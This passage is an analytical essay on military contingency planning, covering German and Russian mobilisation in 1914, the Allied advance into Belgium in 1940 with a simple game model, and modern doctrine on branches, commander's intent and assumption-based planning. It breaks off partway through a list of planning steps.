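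Moltke refused to send the army east. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he thought it unthinkable to redeploy a million men and feared that the French would attack them from behind. In his memoirs, Moltke added that the troops would have arrived as a disorganised crowd with no supplies. The Kaiser told him that his uncle, Moltke the Elder, would have given a different answer. The elder Moltke had beaten France in 1870 and had himself warned that no plan reliably outlasts the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

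They compromised by agreeing that the army would complete the western deployment and the staff would then move troops east. Meanwhile the Kaiser ordered the army to stay out of Luxembourg, which it was about to enter to seize the railways. A small party had already crossed the border and occupied a station, and other soldiers had to drive after it and call it back. The Kaiser telegraphed his cousin, King George V, that for technical reasons he could no longer stop the mobilisation on two fronts, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

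The king's answer arrived late that evening and showed there had been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do as he wanted, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

Moltke's inflexibility probably protected Germany from acting on a false report, so the episode is a poor example of a war plan overriding a head of state's orders, though it is the standard one. The Kaiser wrongly thought the situation had changed so much that the plan no longer suited it. France had ordered its own mobilisation that same afternoon. If Moltke had been able to obey the Kaiser, Germany might have spent the night turning its army away from a French army that was assembling behind it.

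The missing plan would have mattered much more if the offer had been real. Germany could still have held back from attacking France, as the Kaiser promised, but its army would have been assembling on the western frontier while Russia mobilised in the east.

### Could the trains have gone east?

Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the staff's railway section, took Moltke's refusal as an insult to the railwaymen. In 1925 he published a book, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on two fronts"), to show that they could have made the change. According to Tuchman's summary of his charts, if the staff had started on 1 August, it could have had four armies in the east by 15 August and left three in the west.

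The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, but Staabs's plan moves only a little over half of it. The plan also addresses Moltke's fear of a French attack, because it leaves three armies facing France. But Staabs had years to prepare his charts, while the staff would have had hours, with reservists already on their way to their depots. His book is better evidence that the staff could have kept such a plan ready than that anyone could have devised one that evening.

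Later in August, Moltke moved two corps by rail from the western front to East Prussia. The railways could therefore carry troops across Germany after the first deployment, which is what he had offered the Kaiser.

Austria-Hungary's experience suggests that even a prepared alternative might not have been enough. Its staff had planned for war with Serbia and for war with Russia. One group of divisions would go south in either case, a larger group would go to the Russian frontier, and a third could go to either front. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes a decision point on the fifth day of mobilisation, before which the railways could stop or redirect the transports without losing much time.

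Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, sent the third group towards Serbia. On 31 July, after Russia had mobilised, he asked his railway officers to turn it round. They told him this would cause chaos, and that it would be better to let the trains finish the journey and then bring the troops back. Much of the group reached the Russian front late. Conrad had a written alternative and was still within the five days allowed for choosing it. The failure was in execution, which suggests that Staabs's charts were optimistic.

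### Partial mobilisation in Russia

The Tsar's difficulty began with an option that ministers had adopted before the staff had worked it out. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, wanted to put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The decisions of the following week went back and forth:

- *24 July*: the Council of Ministers agreed to prepare four military districts for mobilisation: Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. The Tsar approved this the next day, as *June 28th 1914* (2014) recounts.
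- *28 July*: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Sazonov announced that the four districts would mobilise.
- *29 July, morning*: the Tsar signed two decrees, one for partial mobilisation and one for general mobilisation.
- *29 July, evening*: he allowed the general order to go ahead, then cancelled it after a telegram from the Kaiser. The partial order went out in its place.
- *30 July, afternoon*: Sazonov persuaded him to order general mobilisation again.

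Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War* calls the first of the two decrees basically irrelevant, because the staff had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. According to a contemporary account in *Russian mobilization*, the reasoning was that partial mobilisation would call up the 13 corps meant to fight Austria-Hungary but disrupt the machinery for general mobilisation. If Germany then came to Austria-Hungary's aid, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and East Prussia.

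The dislocation had two causes. Units drew some of their reservists from other districts, so calling up four districts would take men from units in the rest of the country and leave gaps if those units had to mobilise later. The Warsaw district also bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia would need the troops there to fight Austria-Hungary properly, but mobilising them would alarm Germany. Russia's plan had two variants, one with the main weight against Austria-Hungary and the other against Germany, but both assumed war with the two together.

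Nikolai Janushkevich had been chief of the general staff for only about five months, and he did not raise these objections when Sazonov first asked him. His mobilisation specialists raised them afterwards. For several days, therefore, Russian ministers based their diplomacy on a response they believed the army had planned, but the army did not know how to carry it out safely.

Accounts differ on the timing of the last reversal. According to *July 30th, 1914* (2014), the Tsar gave way shortly after four in the afternoon. According to *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, which follows the recollections of Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the army's mobilisation section, Sazonov telephoned Janushkevich with the news at about one. In both versions, men tried to prevent another change of mind. In Dobrorolsky's, Sazonov told Janushkevich to give his orders and then disappear for the whole day. The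 order went out a few minutes after six.

### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor named this view of 1914 in the title of his book *War by Timetable* (1969). Tuchman had already written that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The argument runs as follows:

1. Germany's plan worked only if France fell before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation did lasting damage to it.
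2. Russia needed longer than Germany to mobilise, so its generals wanted to start early.
3. Russia had no safe way to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, so its answer to a Balkan war also threatened Germany.
4. Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone, so its answer to Russia was to invade Luxembourg, Belgium and France. The invasion of Belgium then brought in Britain.

The two missing branches are the third and fourth steps. With either one in place, the leaders would have had a smaller move available.

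The argument is stronger because mobilisation meant different things in the two countries. A Russian army could mobilise and then wait at the frontier for weeks while diplomats talked. The German plan had troops crossing borders within hours of the start of mobilisation, according to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. The article adds that the Russians seem to have believed Germany could wait too. A course handout from MIT similarly suggests that their soldiers talked Sazonov and the Tsar into the first steps, and that the two men did not know until late in the crisis that mobilisation meant war.

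Some accounts leave the leaders more freedom. Levy, a political scientist who applied rational choice theory to the crisis, found that they had limited freedom, which shrank as the crisis went on. He also thought that war was already fairly likely on the day of the assassination, given the states' alliances and interests.

### What the leaders understood

Marc Trachtenberg argued against the timetable view in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He claimed that the political leaders knew what mobilisation meant and made the decisions themselves instead of losing control to their generals.

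When French and Russian generals negotiated their military agreement in 1892, they treated mobilisation as equivalent to declaring war. In November 1912 Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, proposed a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that it might well lead to war, and stopped it. Russian ministers had therefore debated partial mobilisation less than two years before the crisis of July 1914, although Kokovtsov was out of office by then.

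The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also warned Russia on 26 and 29 July. In the second warning, he told Sazonov that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war would then be very hard to prevent. Sazonov therefore knew the danger when he went to see the Tsar on 30 July, whatever he had understood on the 24th. The Tsar knew it too, and hesitated that afternoon because, he said, he would be sending thousands of men to their deaths. Ignorance of the danger may help to explain Russia's earlier measures, but it doesn't explain the most important one, the order for general mobilisation that the Tsar gave that day.

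Trachtenberg returned to the subject in a forum with other historians, *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). The contributors disagree about who was to blame, but none of the three main ones thinks that the timetables took the decision away from the politicians. Trachtenberg points to the preparations Russia began on 24 and 25 July, short of mobilisation, which would let it mobilise faster later. The Russians tried to keep them secret, which he takes as a sign that they knew the risk. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. Russia was exploiting Germany's plan, which depended on a head start that these preparations quietly reduced. But the Germans found out, and by 28 July Moltke was warning that their position was getting worse every day.

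Trachtenberg accepts a limited form of the timetable argument. At three in the morning on 30 July, after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Grey was also becoming more active as a mediator. Russia's general mobilisation, about 14 hours after Bethmann's message, ended these efforts before they could produce a result. But Trachtenberg adds that Russia's military measures had also prompted them. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and he changed course only when it began to mobilise. The risk of war made a settlement possible but also ended the negotiations, so one can't assume that they would have continued without the mobilisation.

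Dale Copeland, another contributor to the forum, considers the order of the mobilisations a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because Russia was growing stronger, while France and Russia mobilised because they correctly saw that war was coming. German sources give this some support. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds that German decision-makers consciously risked war to improve their country's position. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann taking a "calculated risk". In early July, weeks before train timetables became a factor, Bethmann backed a local war against Serbia in the hope of splitting the opposing alliance, and accepted that a continental war might follow.

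In *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, Herwig (2011) emphasizes the small groups, of between five and about a dozen men, who decided for war in each capital. Both the Tsar and the Kaiser said no at some point, but advisers persuaded each of them to change his mind. In his history of the Marne campaign, excerpted on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), Herwig makes the stronger claim that no government deciding for war referred even in passing to an inexorable military timetable.

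That claim is too strong for Russia. On 30 July Sazonov, Sukhomlinov and Janushkevich all believed that delay threatened disaster on the battlefield, and the staff objected to partial mobilisation on technical grounds concerning the call-up. The claim is defensible only if the decision to mobilise and the decision for war are treated as separate, but Herwig himself equates the two in the Tsar's case.

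Italy is better evidence for his position. It was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, and in April 1914 its chief of staff had offered the Austrians troops for a war against Russia and Serbia. When war came, the foreign minister and the prime minister judged that Austria-Hungary had provoked it and declared Italy neutral. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning*, count Italy as the only one of the six major European powers that did not begin the war broadly as it had planned. Having a plan did not force a government to use it. However, Italy was under less pressure than Germany or Russia because nobody was mobilising against it.

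### How much the missing branches mattered

The Tsar plainly preferred a partial mobilisation, and if Russia had prepared a workable one, his generals would have lost their best argument against it. Even the unworkable version frightened Germany into seeking a settlement, as Bethmann's message to Vienna shows. A few more days might have let Bethmann and Grey press their proposals.

But Austria-Hungary's leaders were not inclined to wait. *The First World War* reports that the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, thought Austria-Hungary and Germany must both answer Russia's partial mobilisation by mobilising completely. The Russian gap therefore deprived Europe of a chance of peace, though probably not a large one.

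Germany's lack of an eastern plan affected the size of the war more than whether it happened. Germany declared war on Russia on the evening of 1 August, while the Kaiser still believed in the British offer, so an eastern plan would have sent more men to a war that was starting anyway. But with a plan like the one Staabs drew up, Germany could have fought Russia and defended against France without entering Belgium. The British cabinet was deeply divided until the invasion of Belgium, and without the invasion Britain might have stayed out for longer or altogether.

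Such a plan would have needed generals willing to fight defensively. Van Evera (1984) describes a growing belief across Europe before 1914 that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, even as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. German planners could have written a defensive plan for the west at any time. They chose to attack because they thought it gave them their best chance against two enemies, so the gap in the plan resulted partly from policy.

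Policy decisions caused most of the failure. Germany backed Austria-Hungary knowing that a continental war might follow, Austria-Hungary refused to negotiate, and Russia began preparations that its leaders knew were dangerous. Complete plans would not have changed those choices, but they would have given a way out to leaders who wanted one, as the Tsar did on the evening of 29 July.

The gaps would have been easy to discover in advance. Herwig notes that in almost every country civilian ministers chose not to tell the military about their diplomatic arrangements, so the staffs planned without knowing which limited steps their governments might want to take. Sazonov could have asked in peacetime whether the army was able to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. He asked on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, and a man new to the job gave him the wrong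 answer.

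## The Allied advance into Belgium in May 1940

Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg at dawn on 10 May 1940. The French and British had spent the winter preparing for such an attack and sent their best troops north to meet it, more or less on schedule. But the main German force was further south, in the wooded hills of the Ardennes. It broke through the French line there and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the armies in Belgium. Unlike Germany and Russia in 1914, which had no plan for the smaller war their rulers wanted, the Allies had a plan for an invasion of Belgium, but carrying it out made their position worse.

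General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, planned to hold the Germans for at least two years while France and Britain built up the strength to attack. The fortified Maginot Line protected France's border with Germany, so he expected the Germans to go around it through Belgium. Belgium and the Netherlands were neutral and would not admit Allied troops before a German invasion. The Allies therefore had to decide in advance where their armies would go, then move them there quickly once Germany invaded.

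### The Dyle plan and the Breda variant

Gamelin prepared three versions of the advance, each with its own trigger.

| Plan | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Escaut, September 1939 | Germany invades Belgium, and Belgium does not resist or is slow to ask for help | A short advance to the river Escaut, just inside Belgium |
| Dyle, November 1939 | Germany invades Belgium, and Belgium resists and asks for help at once | An advance of about 60 miles to a line from Antwerp to Namur, partly along the river Dyle |
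| Breda variant, March 1940 | Germany invades the Netherlands | The Dyle advance, with the French Seventh Army going on to Breda, about 100 miles from its start |

*Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985) sets out the timings of the advance and calls the plans "contingency plans, not plans with contingencies built in". Motorised units could reach the Dyle in six hours, and the Allies expected to hold the whole line in force within 48 hours. Infantry without lorries would march only at night, for fear of air attack, and in May the nights were less than eight hours long. The Belgians were supposed to hold the Albert Canal, further east, for five days. This schedule left no time to reconsider once the advance had begun.

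Gamelin had sensible reasons for going so far forward. The Dyle line was 80 miles shorter than the Escaut line and brought in more troops. It also kept the fighting away from the industrial north of France and kept German bombers away from airfields close to Britain. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, argues that Gamelin cared too much about the number of divisions. He wanted 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to make up for Germany's larger army, and by May he had them. By Shuster's count, 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones.

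All three triggers depended on which country Germany invaded and how its government reacted, not on where the Germans put their tanks. Gamelin assumed the main attack would cross the plains of central Belgium. In October 1939 he had considered an attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but thought tanks would come that way only if the main attack further north got stuck. His staff calculated that the Germans would then need eight or nine days to shift their main effort south, which would give ample warning.

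### The objections

The Seventh Army had seven divisions, three of them mechanised or motorised. In the autumn of 1939 Gamelin kept much of it in reserve near Reims, about 50 miles from Sedan, the town where the Germans later crossed the river Meuse. In the Dyle plan he moved it to the far left of the Allied line, and in the Breda variant he sent it into the Netherlands.

General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front in north-eastern France, complained that this sent his reserves far to the north when the main attack might come in the centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question.

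Other commanders doubted that they could get there in time. General Georges Blanchard thought his First Army would need eight days to reach and fortify its section of the Dyle line. General Henri Giraud of the Seventh Army pointed out that his move depended on the Dutch holding a canal line in the south of their country, which they had never planned to do. In April Gamelin learned that the Dutch would retreat towards Amsterdam and Rotterdam instead, but he did not change the plan.

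Lord Gort, who commanded the British force, preferred the Dyle line to the Escaut. But in his despatch, printed in The Gazette, he noted that reaching the Dyle meant moving some 60 miles "against time", and that the French on his right would have to hold a gap near Gembloux with no natural obstacle to tanks. Shortly before the attack he heard that the Belgians had sited their anti-tank barrier much further east than planned, and had not finished it. He still urged the Allies to keep to the Dyle on the British front, because the river was a better obstacle than anything the Belgians might build.

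Georges's objection was the most serious because it applied even if everyone arrived on time. With the Seventh Army gone, the French had 15 divisions in reserve in the north-east, and Gamelin had assigned five of those to the Swiss frontier. The remaining ten included three heavy armoured divisions, but one was not ready for battle and another was already committed to the Gembloux area. Nobody had planned how to move troops from quiet parts of the Maginot Line to wherever the Germans attacked.

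### How the German plan changed

For most of the winter Gamelin was right about the German plan. In the first version, of October 1939, the northern army group would attack through central Belgium towards the Channel ports with 37 divisions, eight of them armoured. Critics inside the German army objected that this would push the Allies back without destroying them. General Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the army group further south, wanted to make the main attack through the Ardennes and trap the Allies in Belgium.

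On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying a staff officer with the invasion plans crash-landed in Belgium. The Belgian chief of staff believed an attack was imminent and opened the frontier to the Allies without his government's consent. A French cavalry column crossed before the mistake was discovered. The Germans changed their plan only slightly that month, but Jacobsen and colleagues think the incident showed them that Belgium would not let the French in before an invasion. German agents and reconnaissance aircraft also found signs that the Allies would advance in strength as soon as an invasion began.

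In mid-February Hitler told his commanders that the Allies still expected the main attack in the north, so it should come where they least expected it. War games that week suggested that the southern army group had too few tanks to get beyond the Meuse, and on 18 February the army high command gave it nearly all the available armour. Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff, had at first opposed Manstein's idea, and Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* credits Hitler's intervention with getting it adopted. On 12 March Gamelin ordered the Breda variant, which sent his mobile reserve even further from the Ardennes.

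*German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) describes how German staffs at every level rehearsed their plans in war games. In the games for the Ardennes attack, an intelligence officer, Colonel Ulrich Liss, played the Allied side. He had the Allies send their best forces into Belgium and respond slowly to the attack further south, so the German staff was testing its plan against something close to the real Dyle plan. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) gives Liss much of the credit for the German victory, and StrategyPage's *Book Review* of it attributes his accuracy to his expert knowledge of the Allies.

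The prediction could have been wrong. General Wilhelm von Leeb, who commanded the army group opposite the Maginot Line, had argued in the autumn that the French would never send so many troops into Belgium that they endangered their own border. If Leeb had been right, the German tanks would have come out of the Ardennes on a few narrow roads with the best French divisions close enough to reach them.

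### From 10 to 16 May

When Belgium appealed for help on the morning of 10 May, Gamelin asked Georges, "can you see how we can do anything else?" Georges could not. The Allies still had an alternative in the Escaut plan, although Shuster says there was none. It would have kept the armies closer to home, but it was meant for use if Belgium did not ask for help.

The Seventh Army's leading units reached Breda on 11 May. The Dutch were already withdrawing north, and German paratroopers held the bridges on the road to Rotterdam. The ten Dutch divisions that Gamelin had hoped to add to his line surrendered on the evening of 14 May.

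On 12 May, near the Belgian town of Hannut, two French mechanised divisions with about 600 armoured vehicles met two German armoured divisions with about 620 tanks. It was the largest tank battle of the campaign, and it looked like the main attack that Gamelin had expected. That evening a German armoured corps under General Heinz Guderian reached the Meuse at Sedan, nearly 70 miles to the south.

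Guderian's infantry crossed the river in rubber boats on the afternoon of 13 May, after hours of bombing. His corps had about 60,000 men, and the French had about 20,000, many of them poorly equipped older reservists. The French had two infantry regiments and two tank battalions available for a counterattack that evening. They attacked with only half of this force, and not until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. A heavy armoured division arrived later on 14 May, but its corps commander, General Flavigny, spread its tanks along about 12 miles to block the roads instead of attacking.

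The plan was still working in Belgium. On 14 and 15 May Blanchard's First Army stopped a German armoured attack in the gap at Gembloux, where the Allies had expected to fight. But the Ninth Army, which held the Meuse north of Sedan, was collapsing, and Giraud left the Seventh Army to take command of the Ninth.

On 16 May the Allies began to retreat from the Dyle. Winston Churchill, who had become prime minister six days earlier, flew to Paris and asked where the strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin answered that there was none. That night and the next day, General Erwin Rommel's division took 10,000 French prisoners and lost one officer and 40 men, according to The New York Review of Books.

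The trigger had occurred and the Allies had carried out the planned response, but that response suited a different attack, so the advance was a false match. The fighting in the north also made the error harder to see. HistoryNet compares the northern attack to a "matador's cloak", but the Allies had good reason to respond to it because the Germans really were invading Belgium and the Netherlands with strong forces.

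### Was the plan, the intelligence or the reaction to blame?

Shuster argues that the critical failure was in the plan, before any fighting began. Gamelin prepared for the attack he thought most likely and ignored a more dangerous one. In Shuster's view, poor tactics only worsened a position that was already hopeless.

May gives more weight to intelligence, arguing that French intelligence had collected many clues pointing to the Ardennes but that nobody put them together. The clues included eight bridges that the Germans had built across the middle Rhine and a growing force opposite Belgium and Luxembourg, where the French counted 20 to 25 German divisions in November and 57 by January. Gamelin had an explanation for each sign. He knew that the Germans kept their armour 60 to 90 miles behind the front so that they could move it quickly, and he took the tanks opposite Luxembourg to be waiting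 for the battle in Belgium. Hitler had also set and cancelled the date of the attack 11 times from November onwards, and these false alarms led the French to take warnings less seriously.

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, Frieser (2013) considers both sides' campaign plans sound and denies that France was bound to lose. He attributes the result to how commanders carried out their plans and improvised once the fighting started. In *The Breaking Point*, Doughty (1990) reconstructs the battle at Sedan from French and German records. He credits the Meuse crossing to the German infantry's skill and methods rather than to superior weapons.

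The delays at Sedan support Frieser against Shuster's word "hopeless". The French had troops close enough to attack a small bridgehead before German tanks could cross, but they waited through the night. Still, an army this slow to react needed more troops behind its weak points, and Gamelin had sent those troops to Breda. His plan probably did more than the slow counterattack to turn a lost river crossing into the loss of a whole army group.

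Better intelligence would have helped only if it had arrived early enough to change the plan. A correct report in March might have kept the Seventh Army at Reims. By 12 May the same report would have been too late, because the army was in the Netherlands, about 150 miles from Sedan, with no orders prepared for bringing it back. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly blame the Allied commanders for having no plan flexible enough to cope when they were wrong about the attack, rather than for failing to predict its exact place and date.

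### When an opponent can predict the response

Hitler chose to attack through the Ardennes partly because of what he expected the Allies to do. Unlike a house fire, an opponent who can predict a response will look for the situation in which that response does the most harm, and then bring that situation about. The Allies had obvious reasons to go into Belgium, so the Germans could predict the move without a copy of Gamelin's orders. They could also trigger it on a day of their choosing by invading Belgium and the Netherlands.

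A simple game shows how much being predictable can add to an army's losses. The Allies either advance into Belgium or hold back, and the Germans put their main attack in the north or in the Ardennes. The numbers are invented Allied losses, which the Allies want to minimize and the Germans want to maximize.

| | Main attack in the north | Main attack in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| Allies advance | 2 | 10 |
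| Allies hold back | 5 | 3 |

If the Germans know that the Allies will advance, they attack through the Ardennes, and the Allies lose 10. If they know that the Allies will hold back, they attack in the north, and the Allies lose 5.

The Allies can do better by leaving the Germans unsure. Let p be the probability that they advance. Their expected losses are then:

- against a northern attack, 2p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 − 3p;
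- against an Ardennes attack, 10p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + 7p.

When p is 0.2, the expected loss is 4.4 wherever the Germans attack. The Germans can raise it by attacking through the Ardennes if the Allies advance more often than that, or in the north if they advance less often. Knowing that p is 0.2 doesn't help the Germans unless they also know which choice the Allies have made this time.

Most of the benefit comes from not advancing predictably. Always holding back, even when the enemy knows it, leads to a loss of 5, only 0.6 more than the best mixture. A commander who dislikes leaving the decision to chance could always hold back and do only slightly worse.

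The game also shows why Gamelin's choice could look right to him. Suppose he thought there was a 90 per cent chance of a northern attack, whatever the Allies did. His average loss would then be 2.8 if he advanced and 4.8 if he held back. In this game, advancing is better whenever the chance of a northern attack is above 70 per cent. That chance was high in the autumn of 1939, when the German plan was still the northern one. His mistake was to treat the chance as fixed, when the Germans could change it after working out what he would do.

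### What the game leaves out

The invented losses cover only the fighting. Gamelin also wanted to keep Britain committed to the war on the continent, and holding back would have meant leaving Belgium and the Netherlands to the Germans. If these considerations matter enough, advancing is better in both columns, and the Allies have no reason to choose at random. The game also assumes that the Germans predict the Allied response perfectly, while the real Germans disagreed about what it would be.

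The game's most important omission is a reserve. The Allies make one choice for the whole army before they know where the main attack is. If they could wait until they knew, they would advance against a northern attack and lose 2, or hold back against an Ardennes attack and lose 3. But if the whole army waited, it would reach the Dyle too late. With a reserve, most of the army can move at once while the rest waits for better information.

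Suppose the Allies advance to the Dyle but leave the Seventh Army at Reims. Advancing with fewer troops might raise the loss from a northern attack from 2 to 3, and having an army near Sedan might cut the loss from an Ardennes attack from 10 to 4. Even if the Germans knew the entire plan, they could inflict a loss of no more than 4, which is less than the 4.4 that the Allies could get by keeping the Germans uncertain of their plan.

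The Seventh Army could not do this job from Breda. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that Gamelin also hoped to use the army there to counterattack the flank of a German advance through Belgium. The army would have had to give up that task to deal with a breakthrough anywhere else.

The value of a reserve also depends on how quickly commanders use it. The figure of 4 assumes that they recognise the main attack in time and strike before the Germans have many tanks across the river. The French had troops within reach of Sedan on the evening of 13 May but did neither. If similar delays raised the loss from an Ardennes attack to 8, the Allies would do better to stay out of Belgium, even if the Germans were certain they would stay out.

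## Branches, commander's intent and assumption-based planning in modern armies

"No plan survives contact with the enemy", the remark for which the elder Moltke is best known, paraphrases a sentence in his essay "On Strategy" (1871). In the translation on WIST, a website of quotations, he concludes that no plan of operations "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main ...". He reasons that victory or defeat in the first battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows, so new decisions have to start from the result.

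Moltke valued planning. In the same essay, he wrote that a staff can work out the first assembly of its armies long in advance, and that a mistake at this stage is hard to correct for the rest of the campaign. He would have planned the railway deployment in detail and left decisions after the first battle to people who knew how it had gone. The popular version of his remark drops the word "certainty" and makes planning sound pointless.

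### Branches and sequels

American officers now plan some way past the first battle, but in outline and with alternatives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* calls Joint Publication 5-0 the "keystone document" for planning operations involving more than one service. It also describes such doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount in all situations, so officers can depart from the doctrine without seeking permission.

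In this doctrine, a *branch* is an option built into the main plan for changing a force's task or direction if an anticipated event occurs. A *sequel* is a follow-on operation for one possible outcome of the current one, such as success or stalemate. American planners use "branch" to mean only the alternative action, and attach the trigger to it separately.

A *decision point* is a place and time at which the commander expects to have to choose. Each one has *information requirements*, the facts the commander will need to make that choice. Staff officers find decision points by war-gaming the operation, then draw them on a map called a *decision support template*, along with the places to watch and the expected movements of both sides.

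Suppose a brigade has orders to seize a bridge so that the division behind it can cross the river the next morning. An enemy tank battalion is in a town 60 kilometres east of the bridge. If it moves west, the brigade's reserve will block it at a pass 40 kilometres from the town. The staff works backwards from the pass:

1. At 20 kilometres an hour, the tanks reach the pass two hours after they leave the town.
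2. The reserve needs 75 minutes to get there and prepare, so the commander must give the order within 45 minutes of the tanks' departure.
3. A report takes 15 minutes to reach the commander, and deciding and issuing orders takes another ten. Somebody therefore has to see the tanks within 20 minutes, before they have gone seven kilometres.

The staff marks the first six kilometres of road west of the town, assigns a drone to watch it, and writes down the information requirement, which is whether the tank battalion has started west. Gamelin's 1940 plan had no comparable decision point once the advance into Belgium had begun.

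An enemy who guesses the trigger could send a few tanks down the road as a decoy. The staff can guard against this by requiring the drone to count at least 20 tanks. But 20 tanks driving 100 metres apart take about six minutes to pass, and the observers had only 20 minutes. A stricter trigger reduces false matches but leaves less time to respond.

A branch covers only an event that somebody anticipated. Each one also takes staff time to prepare, so a brigade will have a few at most.

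### The purpose behind the order

Suppose the brigade arrives to find that the enemy has destroyed the bridge, which nobody planned for. The order to seize it is now useless, but the commander knows the purpose of the order and can choose his response accordingly. If the purpose was to get the division across, he can look for a ford or a place to build a floating bridge. If it was to stop the enemy from crossing, the demolition has already achieved that, and he can simply guard the bank.

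*Commander's intent* is a short statement of the reason for an operation and the situation the commander wants at the end. In *mission command*, the leadership style built around it, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. The idea owes much to the German army, whose leaders accepted less control in return for subordinates who would act without waiting for orders. Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent*, traces the need for such initiative to the 18th century, when battles began to spread out and speed up until commanders had to let others make decisions. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* adds a current reason, that clear intent matters more when an enemy is likely to disrupt communications.

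A commander's intent is a default branch that gives people a goal instead of an action. Following it takes more thought than following "land at the nearest airport" because they still have to decide what to do. It also stops working as a default if the commander fills it with instructions. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, one brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that mostly told each unit what to do. A unit that couldn't carry out its listed task had also failed the intent, and had nothing to fall back on.

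### A test with sixteen company commanders

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports an experiment on whether subordinates respond to unexpected events as their superior would want. Four American battalions took part, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders knew the study's purpose, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

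Each battalion received a brigade order, based on a real training exercise, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commander and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders, and afterward briefed him on them.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their task, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to decide what to do in both situations. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and he judged whether their answers matched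 his.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 per cent. Shattuck questions six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the information and happened to reach the expected decision. The other three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he wanted, but he accepted them because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34 per cent.

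The officers whose answers matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those whose answers didn't match mostly never mentioned the intent. Shattuck also found more specific problems:

- Some made tactical errors. One moved his company when there was too little time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way.
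- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but left it out of their picture of the battle.
- Some kept to their assigned task when a major event nearby put the whole battalion's purpose at risk.
- Some disagreed with their superior about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

The officers who kept to their task made a false match, even though the report in front of them described the new situation. Shattuck also found no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders, and so presumably knew them better, matched more often. Their time under those commanders ranged from one week to 21 months.

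The sample is small. Even if all 32 responses were independent, 11 matches would be consistent with a true rate between about 20 and 52 per cent. A matching decision also wasn't necessarily a good one, because the battalion commander's own answer may have been wrong. Every company commander had a statement of intent, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done worse without one.

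It does undermine the assumption that people who drop a plan will then act sensibly together, which makes setting plans aside look attractive. If each of four company commanders independently had a 53 per cent chance of matching, all four would match only about 8 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher if some battalion commanders explain themselves better than others, but companies that each improvise can easily fail to act together.

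Shattuck's explanation is that commanders write their intent with one battle in mind, but subordinates need it only when they find themselves in a different one. Army schools taught officers to write statements of intent but gave them almost no practice in interpreting them. The battalion commanders said the experiment had shown them how well they were communicating, so armies could also use it as training. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) cites research on nuclear power stations, where operators also have to apply instructions from people who aren't in the room.

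### Looking for the assumptions

Intent helps people after a plan has stopped fitting. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a way to find out beforehand where it is likely to stop. They worked at RAND, a research institute, and developed the method for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. The collapse of the Soviet Union then made even the near future hard to predict. Their method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

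1. *Find the load-bearing assumptions.* An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly were it false.
2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period that the plan covers.
3. *Choose signposts.* A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable the assumption is.
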